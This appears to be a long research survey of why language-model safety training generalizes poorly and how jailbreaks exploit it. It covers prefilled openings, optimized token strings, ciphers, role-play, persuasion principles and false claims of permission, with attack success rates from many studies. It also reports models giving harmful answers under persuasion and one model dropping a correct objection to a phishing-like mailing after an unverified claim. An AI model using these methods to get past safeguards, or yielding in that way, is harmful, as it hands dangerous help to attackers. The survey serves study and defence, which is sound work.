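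The theorem is weaker than it looks when applied to real text. The proof shows that the sensitivity of predictions to the logits is at most √(2ε), which is 0.14 when ε is 0.01. But Lyu and colleagues measured an average probability of about 0.5, which gives a limit of 1, and the sensitivity can never exceed 1 anyway. Part of the result also comes from the condition on the learning rate, which limits how far the whole training run can move the model.

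Long answers raise another difficulty because their many later tokens can together get a bigger push than the first few, even if each one gets a much smaller push. One Llama-2 refusal quoted by Qi and colleagues runs to 325 tokens. If its first 5 tokens each got a push of 0.99 and the other 320 each got 0.02, the early pushes would add up to 4.95 and the later ones to 6.4.

Supervised fine-tuning on refusals never shows the model a harmful answer, which is enough to explain why it changes so little of what the model writes after a harmful start. DPO does show the model harmful answers, as the rejected half of each pair. Gradient concentration helps explain why DPO might still do little to lower the probability of those answers' later tokens.

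### Undoing safety training in six steps

Qi and colleagues also measured gradients in a real model, but while training it to comply with harmful requests rather than refuse them. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The model gave the first few tokens of these answers much lower probabilities than the rest, and the gradients there were correspondingly larger. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens.

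To test whether the change in the opening was responsible, they repeated the fine-tuning with a loss that strongly limited changes to the first five tokens and only weakly limited changes to the others. Fine-tuning without this constraint had raised the success rate to 88.9% for Llama and 81.6% for Gemma. With it, the rates were 4.6% and 1.9%. This is stronger evidence than the KL measurements, because the researchers intervened on the opening and observed the effect on the answers.

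The constraint also reduced accidental damage. Training Llama on a harmless task, summarising conversations, normally raised its attack success rate to 23.4%, but with the constraint the rate was 3.2%. The model learned to summarise almost as well, although its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could apply such a constraint, but the constraint would not stop an attacker from retraining an open model without it.

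### Is it position or predictability?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues offer a rival explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. They argue that late tokens depend on more context, which dilutes their gradient, and that early tokens influence everything after them, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many parts of the loss. This explanation attributes a token's weak signal to its late position, whereas in the 1 − p calculation the signal is weak only if the model already predicts the token.

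The dilution argument is doubtful for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, because every prediction passes through the same number of layers, wherever it occurs. The explanations also differ on surprising tokens late in an answer, which should get a strong push from training if predictability is what matters. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer, its divergence from the base model rose at later positions. This fits the predictability explanation better, although it doesn't exclude some dilution.

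Bach and colleagues also count "base-favored" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. They treat these as signs of unfinished training, but even a perfectly trained model would have them, because probabilities must add up to 1 and raising one token's probability always lowers another's. For harmful requests, the count fell from about 45 near the start of an answer to 35 later on. For harmless ones, it fell from 30 to 25. Since it fell for both, some of the growing agreement between the two models probably has nothing to do with safety. Any two models may agree more as a text becomes easier to predict.

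In their next, more informative experiment, they lowered the logits of tokens the base model favored while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This exaggerated the changes made by safety training. The success rate of a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while most scores on general tests changed by only a point or two. Safety training had apparently left a useful tendency at later positions too, but one too weak to stop the harmful answer on its own.

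### Newer models and other training methods

The pattern persists in newer open models. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bach and colleagues found that KL divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. When they supplied longer harmful openings, the attack succeeded on 23.0% of requests for the oldest model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, but on 90.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 96.1% for Qwen-3-8B. Qwen-3 often reasoned explicitly about safety after the forced opening, but 136 of the 145 answers in which it did so were still harmful.

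All of these are small open models. Outside researchers can't repeat the KL divergence measurement on the leading closed models, because it requires next-token probabilities from both the base and safety-trained versions, and the developers don't publish the base versions.

The depth of safety training also depends on the method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied ordinary DPO to versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B that no longer had their original guardrails. Across 200 harmful answers, the training lowered the log-probability of tokens between positions 20 and 100 by an average of 3.3, which makes a typical harmful token about 27 times less likely. The training therefore reached well beyond the first few tokens, perhaps because DPO's training pairs include harmful answers. Prefilling still succeeded on 34% to 60% of requests,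 depending on the model.

Kumar and colleagues got better results by ordering the training pairs from easy to hard and training in three stages, measuring each stage's changes from the end of the previous one. The average drop between positions 20 and 100 rose to 9.0, and prefilling succeeded on 15% to 29% of requests. They describe this as deeper alignment. But the drop grew about 2.7-fold at those positions and about threefold over the whole answer, so the method seems to have strengthened the training everywhere without shifting it towards later tokens.

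Another approach is to delay the decision. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model learns to write an assessment of the request, then a token that marks its decision, and then its answer. The trained model diverged from an unaligned counterpart throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision, and then progressively less. This fits Young's theory that training acts where the outcome is still open, whether or not that is at the beginning. The paper's claim that this design removes the single point that attackers exploit is less certain, because the two models still converge after the decision, and an attacker who could control the decision might meet little resistance afterwards.

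*SAVeR²* (2026) reports a clearer exception. It trains reasoning models with rewards that a program can check, and divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts but low on general ones. This shows that training can change more than the first few words, but the divergence could partly reflect a new style of reasoning, so it doesn't show that the model would stop a harmful answer partway through.

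In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) directly compared ways of training three base models to refuse. They tested the models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, which they presented both plainly and in disguise. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 34.3% after supervised fine-tuning on refusals, 6.7% when the examples also explained the safety decision, and 1.2% after ORPO, a form of preference training. ORPO used a different set of training examples, which may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also traced refusal through the network's layers, not along the tokens of the answer, so the results don't show whether ORPO extended the effect of safety training beyond the first few words.

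Some researchers have suggested that fine-tuning and preference training change a model's behaviour more easily than its underlying knowledge and reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, reports that the evidence is compatible with this idea in selected models but doesn't show that such training affects only style.

A model with shallow safety training can still represent whether its answer is harmful as it writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted answers partway through with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, then examined the network's internal state at that marker. The further an answer had gone, the more clearly this state distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones. The state at the last token the model had written separated them much less clearly.

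## Why does safety training on one kind of prompt leave gaps?

Safety training covers only a small sample of the prompts a model can understand, and even on familiar kinds of prompt it competes with other things the model has learned to do. This helps explain why a model that reliably refuses a harmful request in plain words may start to answer the same request in another form. Shallow safety alignment helps explain only why the model finishes a harmful answer once it has begun.

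### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) named these two problems in *Jailbroken*. Competing objectives occur when the goals of continuing text, following instructions and staying safe conflict. Suppose a prompt contains a harmful request and an instruction about how to word the answer. The instruction looks harmless, and training usually rewards following such instructions. If refusals rarely use the required wording, following the instruction makes a refusal unlikely.

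Mismatched generalization occurs when a model can handle kinds of input that its safety training doesn't cover. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model might learn from web pages to follow instructions in an obscure encoding. If its safety examples are all in ordinary prose, it may follow a harmful instruction written in that encoding.

More varied examples could in principle fix mismatched generalization. Competing objectives are more stubborn, because the training target itself contains the conflict. In a common form of RLHF, developers adjust the model to maximise

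score − β × D(new model ‖ old model)

The score comes from the model that predicts people's preferences. D is the KL divergence from the model before RLHF, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. The penalty stops the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Wei and colleagues note that OpenAI's method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, included such a penalty and another term for predicting ordinary text.

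If we leave that further term aside, the best possible model for this target multiplies the old model's odds of refusing by exp(Δ / β), where Δ is how much higher a refusal scores than a harmful answer. If Δ / β were 7, for example, the odds would rise about 1,100-fold. If the old model complied with a plain harmful request nine times for every refusal, the new model would refuse 99.2% of the time. But if a crafted prompt made the old model comply 9,999 times for every refusal, the same increase would bring refusals up to only about 10%. This is true even if the training data included the crafted prompt, because beyond that point the penalty outweighs the gain from refusing more often.

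Developers can reduce the conflict by lowering β or scoring refusals more highly. But a lower β also lets the model's other behaviour drift further. Wei and colleagues suggest that a full solution may mean teaching human values from pretraining onwards, instead of adding them at the end.

### Tests on the models of 2023

To test their explanation, Wei and colleagues attacked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which newer models have since replaced. They took 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, the trial attacks that developers run on their models. They presented each prompt in 30 ways, including the plain wording, and labelled the answers by hand. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, whatever its quality. They then ran the three strongest attacks on GPT-4 and Claude with 317 more prompts that they hadn't looked at while designing the attacks.

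For all three models, each of the 32 prompts had at least one attack that worked. On the larger set, the same was true of 96% of prompts for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. The best single attack, which combined several techniques, succeeded on 94% of the 32 prompts for GPT-4, but most simple techniques succeeded on fewer than half.

The best evidence for the explanation comes from variants that keep an attack's form but remove the supposed cause. The table shows results for GPT-4 on the 32 prompts.

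| How the prompt presents the request | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Plain wording | 3% |
| With an instruction to open agreeably | 22% |
| With an instruction to open neutrally | 6% |
| With rules against the usual wording of refusals | 25% |
| With the same rules inverted | 0% |
| Encoded request and encoded answer | 34% |
| Encoded request only | 9% |
| Encoded answer only | 6% |

Extra instructions alone evidently don't get past the model's guardrails, since inverting the rules removed their effect completely. The result for the neutral opening is weaker evidence because it is based on a difference between seven prompts and two.

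Mismatched generalization alone doesn't explain the encoding results well. Encoding the answer as well as the request raised the success rate from 9% to 34%, but this should have made little difference if the only problem were that safety training had never covered encoded requests. Wei and colleagues think this suggests that the part of the answer already generated influences whether the model refuses. The two failure modes can therefore work together in one attack. The evidence for both is indirect, because outsiders couldn't inspect the training data of these closed models.

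Claude v1.3 shows the limits of training against known attacks. It refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, and it even refused a harmless request in the same role-play form. Other attacks still got past its refusals on all 32 test prompts.

### Good on average, weak in the worst case

Ordinary training chooses the model f that minimises an average loss,

E[L(f(x), y)]

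where x is a prompt from the training data, y is the right response and L measures how far the model's response is from it. An attacker doesn't draw prompts at random from that data. In an invented example, 99.9% of test prompts are ordinary, and the model refuses 99.9% of them. The other 0.1% are unusual, and the model refuses only 10% of those. Its average refusal rate is

0.999 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.998

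or 99.8%, yet an attacker who uses only the unusual kind succeeds 90% of the time.

Developers who judge a model by its average also have little reason to fix this. Raising refusals of ordinary prompts from 99.9% to 99.99% would improve the average by 0.09 percentage points. Refusing every unusual prompt would improve it by the same amount, but only that would stop the attacker. A developer might not notice the problem, since a random test of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no unusual ones.

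Adversarial training replaces the average case with the worst. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, write its target as

E[max L(f(t(x)), y)]

where the maximum runs over every change t in a set T. These are changes to the prompt, such as disguises, that leave the right response the same. The difficulty is that the developer has to know T. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a safety policy can settle whether a given disguised request is still harmful, but nobody can list all the possible disguises in advance. Developers train against the attacks they know, and attackers then find others.

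Safety training on some kinds of prompt doesn't reliably protect a model against others. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model on some kinds of unfinished prompt left it more vulnerable to most of the other kinds.

Good test results can hide gaps in safety training. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes training a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the direct one. The training uses 100 harmful requests with their disguised versions, and the test uses 100 different requests with disguises of the same kind. Such a test can show that a model recognises a familiar disguise around a new request, but not that it would recognise a new disguise.

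### Ordinary rewordings

Prompts unlike those used in safety training can still look ordinary. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) started with 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and used language models to generate about 1,000 related questions for each. They didn't ask those models for jailbreaks or adjust the questions based on the tested models' answers.

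GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, refused all 100 original requests. For each request, it gave harmful answers to an average of 36 of the 1,000 related questions. But for 89 of the 100 requests, it answered at least one related question harmfully. A developer who looked only at the average would think the model rarely fails, even though a patient user could get past its refusals on most topics.

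The 89% figure may be somewhat too high. With 1,000 questions per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000 on average would make 63% of requests look broken by chance. But 68% of requests had at least ten successes, which such errors would almost never produce.

The questions also contained details that a person asking for the first time might not know, because the models wrote them to fit harmful answers from a model without safety training. Some had probably drifted from the original request too. In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, questions more similar to the original succeeded less often. Plain paraphrases are a better test, and they were less effective. Out of about 1,000 paraphrases of each request, at least one worked against GPT-4o for 67% of requests, and at least ten worked for 38%. Even so, a model that had learned to recognise the harmful purpose of a request shouldn't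 fail this often on paraphrases.

### Does a larger model close the gap?

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not solve either problem and might make mismatched generalization worse, because a larger model can follow more kinds of input. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoded requests and gave harmful answers to 3% of them, compared with 34% for GPT-4. But GPT-4 was less vulnerable to the most popular role-play attack, which worked on 75% of prompts, compared with 97% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

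Later studies mostly support the claim about scale alone. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters to classify text, then attacked them by adding strings of tokens to the input. When the task was judging film reviews, the smallest model nearly always failed under attack, while the largest failed less than 20% of the time. When the task was detecting spam, however, making the model over fifty times larger sometimes made it more vulnerable.

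Comparisons of chat models also give little evidence that larger models resist attacks better. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no correlation (0.11) between size and average attack success among small models. Larger models did worse against some attacks in readable language, perhaps because they understood the attacks better. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that attacks succeeded less often on larger models (a correlation of −0.64), but it tested only seven models, so this could be chance. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model failed on 62.0% of attacks, about twice the 30.8% for a Llama model less than half its size.

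These comparisons mix the effect of size with the effect of different training. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) used the same training data to teach two sizes of Llama 3.1 to refuse. The data contained either 800 or 5,000 plain harmful requests, alongside helpful examples. Both models were then tested on plain requests and on four kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. The table shows attack success rates.

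| Kind of prompt | 8B model, 800 requests | 8B model, 5,000 requests | 70B model, 800 requests | 70B model, 5,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.5% | 3.5% | 11.0% | 1.5% |
| Role-play | 31.5% | 45.5% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| Pretend cipher | 50.0% | 58.0% | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Historical framing | 66.0% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Persuasive argument | 84.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% |

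More data made both models safer on plain requests, but it helped on some unfamiliar kinds and hurt on others. With 5,000 training requests, the larger model did much worse than the smaller one on role-play and ciphers but better on the other two kinds. These comparisons are imperfect because the larger training set also had a higher proportion of helpful examples, and the team updated only a small set of added weights in the 70B model. Still, neither a bigger model nor more of the same data came close to closing the gap.

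Wang, Qin and colleagues explain this with a rough version of a classic bound from machine learning:

test error ≤ training error + distance between training and test prompts + a constant

The distance depends on how the model represents the prompts internally. Training on more plain requests can reduce the training error, but it does little to reduce the distance if the model has learned only to associate certain phrasings with refusal. Since this is an upper limit on the error, a large distance allows a high error but doesn't guarantee one.

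With suitable training, larger models do seem to generalize further. Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers against attack strings at the end of the input. Larger models needed fewer of these examples, but more computing power, to become equally robust. When the researchers moved the string to 90% of the way through the input, the larger models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones lost more. When they moved it to the beginning, no model kept much protection.

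Wei and colleagues also claimed that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call safety-capability parity. A safety mechanism that can't decode a request can't determine whether it is harmful, but it could block every request it can't decode. Parity is therefore necessary only if developers also want the model to stay useful on unfamiliar input, which they nearly always do. One way to achieve parity is to use the model's own abilities to evaluate requests.

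### Teaching a model to reason about a policy

OpenAI took this approach with its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of a safety policy and how to apply it. Ordinary safety training shows the model many examples of good responses and leaves it to infer the rules. Deliberative alignment has four steps:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
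2. They put the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt and collect answers whose chains of thought refer to it. Another model that can see the policy filters these answers.
3. They remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy by itself.
4. They use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with rewards from a model that can see the policy.

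In OpenAI's main example, a user sends o1 a harmful request in a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells it to answer without printing the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, identifies the trick, works through the policy and decides to refuse. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow this cipher, and warned that a later model might follow it without the safeguards. In OpenAI's example, o1 used its ability to read the cipher to recognise the harm.

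OpenAI reports that the method generalizes strongly to unfamiliar situations, and that o1 resists jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refuses fewer harmless requests. But the two models differ in far more than their safety training, so the comparison can't show how much the policy contributed. The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, adds that the test jailbreaks targeted models without this kind of reasoning, and expects new attacks on the chain of thought.

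The experiment by Wang, Qin and colleagues better isolates the effect of reasoning. They trained further copies of the same two Llama models on the same harmful requests, but put reasoning before each refusal, which GPT-4o had written under a set of guidelines. As in deliberative alignment, they then removed the guidelines from the prompts. With 5,000 requests, success rates in both models fell to 4% for role-play and zero for ciphers. In the two models respectively, they fell to 17% and 19% for historical framing, and to 44% and 38% for persuasive arguments. The models had seen none of these kinds of prompt in training, so this is good evidence that reasoning can extend refusals to new kinds of prompt.

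However, these guidelines mostly covered how to think, for example by breaking a problem into steps and scoring the safety of each, and gave no detailed policy on what to refuse. The improvement may therefore come from reasoning and self-checking in general. The researchers also used the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, to select training examples and score the final tests, which could have favoured their method.

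Another test shows that rules can help too. An attack that keeps rewriting its prompt succeeded 68% of the time against the 8B model trained to reason and 58% of the time against the 70B model. The team noticed that most of the successful prompts invented a role or a scenario, and added a guideline about this to the models' input. The rates fell to 14% and 4%. The same guideline barely helped the models trained only to refuse, against which the attack still succeeded 96% and 84% of the time. Reasoning training apparently let the models apply a new rule without retraining, though people still had to see the attack before they could write the rule.

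Newer results also support this, though with smaller gains over good alternatives. *STAR-S* (2026) trains models to reason about safety rules and to learn from their own reasoning. Before this training, Qwen3-14B had an average safety score of 93.6 out of 100 on plain harmful requests but only 20.8 across six kinds of jailbreak. Afterwards it scored 94.2 on the jailbreaks. A simpler fine-tuning baseline reached 87.4, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the full method. The advantage over the baseline was largest on an attack that disguises requests as code, where STAR-S scored 94.8 and the baseline scored 66.0.

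Broader training data can help even when it isn't about safety. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) trained models on trick questions, whose obvious reading is misleading. This made the models more resistant to jailbreaks in most settings, and it consistently made later safety training more effective. It also made them refuse harmless requests more often. The models may have learned to respond more cautiously to any prompt that might be misleading, which would explain both the added resistance to jailbreaks and the added refusals.

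### Where policy reasoning falls short

Reasoning ability alone doesn't make a model safe. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that training on harmless reasoning problems can weaken a model's refusals, because the model may start to reason its way around them. Adding a few training examples that reason from safety policies restored the refusals. Training on policies also has limits. When *UniGuard* (2026) added policies to the training of a small safety classifier, the classifier's score rose from 64.8 to 70.3 on a benchmark with similar policies but barely changed on two others.

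Models can also learn the style of policy reasoning without fully changing their behaviour. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six student models of various sizes on reasoning written by seven teacher models. The students still gave some harmful answers, and in those answers their predictions stayed closer to the ones they made before the training. Stronger teachers didn't always produce safer students.

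Many of these failures were also unstable. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each prompt, a large share of the prompts that had first produced a harmful answer produced safe ones more than half the time. Choosing a safer answer from the eight cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks. An attacker can use the same instability by repeating the prompt until a harmful answer appears.

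More reasoning time can make a model more robust, but the benefit depends on the task. Zaremba and colleagues varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training them against the attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with a hostile instruction inserted, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as reasoning time increased. They also applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 harmful requests and averaged only the worst tenth of the results for each request, which is much closer to the worst case than an ordinary average. Longer reasoning made the models safer by this measure too.

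Forty human red-teamers also found o1-preview harder to break when it reasoned more, but they still succeeded. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. Of the successful prompts carried over from other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when the parts of an attack resemble the training data. If so, it extends the protection that training provides but can't fill gaps in that training. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning made open models safer when attackers couldn't access the reasoning, but less safe when they could.

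Longer reasoning helped least when the policy was unclear. Zaremba and colleagues had a model rewrite harmful requests up to 25 times, using feedback from earlier failures. This attacking model usually succeeded against o1 within a few attempts, however long o1 reasoned. The rewriting often removed the harmful purpose and left a general question on the same subject, such as online privacy. The judge still compared the answer with the original request and counted it as harmful, but a model following its policy might be right to answer the new question. Better generalization can't resolve such cases, because the developer first has to decide what information the model should give someone whose purpose it can't know.

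## What are the main families of bypass, and what does each exploit?

Most jailbreaks use one or more of eight techniques. Some techniques need access to the model's weights or to the start of its answer, but most need only a chat window. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the weakness they exploit. It adds a third weakness, lack of robustness, to competing objectives and mismatched generalization. A model lacks robustness when its safety training covers a kind of request, but with so few examples that a small change to the prompt can prevent a refusal. This can be hard to distinguish in practice from mismatched generalization, and many attacks exploit several weaknesses at once.

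### Controlling the answer's opening

An attacker can exploit shallow safety alignment directly by writing the first words of the model's answer. This requires an open-weight model or an interface that accepts prefilling.

Struppek and colleagues tried 23 kinds of opening, with five versions of each, on 179 plainly harmful requests. The best single kind worked on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on over 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-OSS. When success meant that at least one of the 115 openings worked, the rate approached 100% for nearly every model. The most resistant of the large models, Qwen3-Next Thinking, still failed on 75% of requests. Larger models generally resisted no better than smaller ones.

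Trying 115 openings gives an attacker 115 chances, so as a comparison the team sent each request 115 times without a forced opening. DeepSeek-R1 still gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests, so much of its high failure rate under attack can be reached without prefilling. Kimi-K2-Thinking refused far more consistently in the comparison, but failed on over 90% of requests when the attacker wrote the opening.

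Providers can block prefilling, as Anthropic still does on Claude Fable 5.2. A chat user can then only ask for a particular opening, and a model can be trained to ignore that request. Providers can't block prefilling on open-weight models, so the only protection left is training the model to stop after a bad start.

### Machine-optimized strings

A program can search for a string of tokens that makes a refusal unlikely. In a common version, the attacker adds a string s to a harmful request x, and the program looks for the s that maximises

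log p(y | x, s)

where y is the opening of a compliant answer. The string does indirectly what prefilling does directly, because it raises the probability that the model will write the compliant opening itself. With access to the weights, the program can calculate which changes to the string are likely to help. Without them, it has to learn from the model's responses to many queries. The resulting string often looks like gibberish, so it exploits a lack of robustness more than any misunderstanding of the request. In the comparison with diffusion models, an attack of this kind succeeded on about half of the requests for Llama-3-8B.

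Some newer searches target the filters around a model. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested one called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which looks for text that stops a classifier from blocking the request after it. A single run against Anthropic's own deployed classifier produced 135 usable strings. With these strings, 92% to 100% of exchanges on 25 harmful biology prompts passed the classifier, depending on the Claude model. Most of the other jailbreaks they tested hardly ever got past it.

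Zhu and colleagues also tested the models on multiple-choice science questions with and without the strings. The strings lowered accuracy by less than 5%, so an attacker can get past the filter without making the model much less capable.

These figures don't show how often the attack produces a harmful answer. The evasion rate counts every exchange the classifier let through, including any in which the model itself refused. The accuracy test doesn't measure refusals of harmful requests either.

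Developers can train filters on strings they have found, though a new search may find others. An attacker with the weights can search in private, but a search through a provider's interface needs many queries, which gives the provider a chance to notice and suspend the account.

### Encodings and less common languages

Ciphers and unfamiliar languages exploit mismatched generalization, and the attacker needs only a chat window.

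Well-known disguises have become much less effective on some leading models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. The fixed disguises included encodings, ciphers, text split into pieces, a few worked examples and a familiar role-play template. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

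| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 7.7% | 4.7% (partial test) | Not tested |
| Search through a tree of rewritten prompts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of encoded requests in 2023. The two tests used different requests and judges, but the gap between their results is large enough to suggest real progress. The gap doesn't show that every encoding has stopped working, because developers could have trained against the publicly known disguises used in the tests.

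More elaborate ciphers are harder to decode, and they used to make a model's answers much less accurate because the model spent its effort on decoding. Of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested, 19 used ciphers. Across all 28, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning effort. In a check of answers from three models, the models that decoded the cipher more often also got more answers right, with a correlation of 0.79. Accuracy fell more for longer jailbreaks and for questions that required more reasoning.

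Some of the complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of exchanges past Anthropic's classifier, but they reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. That loss should shrink as models improve. A model that decodes ciphers better is also better able to recognise what it has decoded, as o1 did in OpenAI's example, but only if its training makes use of that ability.

The evidence on less common languages is weaker, since few of the answers in the tests with Zulu, Scots Gaelic and Arabizi were useful to an attacker. Stronger models might understand more of these requests, so they would also have to get better at refusing them to keep the rate of harmful answers low.

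### Role-play, persuasion and false claims of permission

These attacks leave the request readable but give the model a different reason to answer it. They exploit competing objectives, since training rewards a model for staying in a requested role, cooperating with professionals and trusting what users say about their work.

A claim of permission also creates a problem that a model can't solve by understanding the text better. The distribution p(y | x) depends only on the text x, so an honest security tester and a criminal who send the same text get answers from the same distribution. If 99 of every 100 people who send a certain text are honest, refusing it turns away 99 legitimate users to stop one attacker, while answering it helps the attacker along with them.

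Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, ran the largest experiment on persuasion. The team, based around the Wharton School, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. They asked how to make six regulated substances and tested seven principles from the psychology of persuasion. For each principle they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. Running every combination 500 times gave

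3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 prompts × 500 = 126,000 conversations

A language model scored the answers, and its scores correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. Average compliance rose from 35.3% with control prompts to 51.3% with persuasion.

| Principle | Control prompt | Persuasive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (an easier request first) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
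| Social proof (others do it) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity (little time left) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (a favour first) | 24% | 31% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. The absolute rates are less informative because, after a pilot test, the team chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. The rates would probably be lower for requests that models refuse reliably.

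Compliance with the control prompts, which used no persuasion principle, ranged from 19% to 57% depending on the scenario and format. That difference is bigger than the average effect of persuasion. Some of the models' vulnerability may therefore have less to do with social pressure than with how a request looks.

Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn human patterns of deference and cooperation from their training text, and that human feedback then reinforces these patterns. The experiment didn't test this explanation. Commitment, the strongest principle, may have a simpler cause. The model had already answered a related request in the same conversation, so its compliant answer was part of the context for the next answer.

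The team's earlier study of GPT-4o mini found a larger increase, from 33.4% to 72.1%. The newer models sometimes noted in their reasoning that they were being flattered, which may have helped them resist it. But the earlier study used a milder request, to insult the user, so reasoning can't account for the whole difference.

Franco found that similar models can differ in how well they resist persuasion. A single persuasive rewrite of each request, written without seeing any reply from the target, succeeded on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.6% of requests to its successor, Fable 5.1. The newer version seems easier to persuade, although part of the increase may come from the newer model that Franco used to write the prompts for Fable 5.1. On requests about psychological manipulation, persuasion combined with tree search succeeded in 45.6% of attempts against Fable 5.1.

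Fable 5 also returned an empty reply to 44% of the prompts in the persuasion and tree-search tests. When Franco counted only the prompts that got a non-empty reply, Fable 5's rate under persuasion was still only 0.7%, compared with 9.5% for Fable 5.1. Under tree search, the two rates were closer, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1.

In a small manual check of successful persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the answers began with a refusal or with defensive or educational language but then gave the harmful content.

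### What attackers do in practice

Real attackers seem to rely heavily on simple claims of permission. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs and other files that attackers had accidentally exposed on their machines. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers mostly used closed models.

Talos found that many attackers simply said they owned the equipment they wanted to attack. Others described their work as a security competition or a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays people to report flaws. Some tried to approve risky actions in advance through files that the model would read. Talos found no sophisticated encoding in these attempts.

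In one case, a man running a bulk-email operation asked whether it was legal. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and that the messages resembled phishing. It withdrew its objection when he said the addresses came from former users of his own service, and it even suggested an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other sources. The request was not disguised, and the model had correctly identified the problem before it accepted his unverified claim.

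Talos doesn't report how many requests the models refused, so the logs can't be used to calculate a success rate. Careful attackers may also use more advanced methods and leave fewer files behind. Cisco sells security products, including some for AI systems, so it benefits commercially from evidence that built-in guardrails are weak. The individual cases still show what was enough for these attackers.

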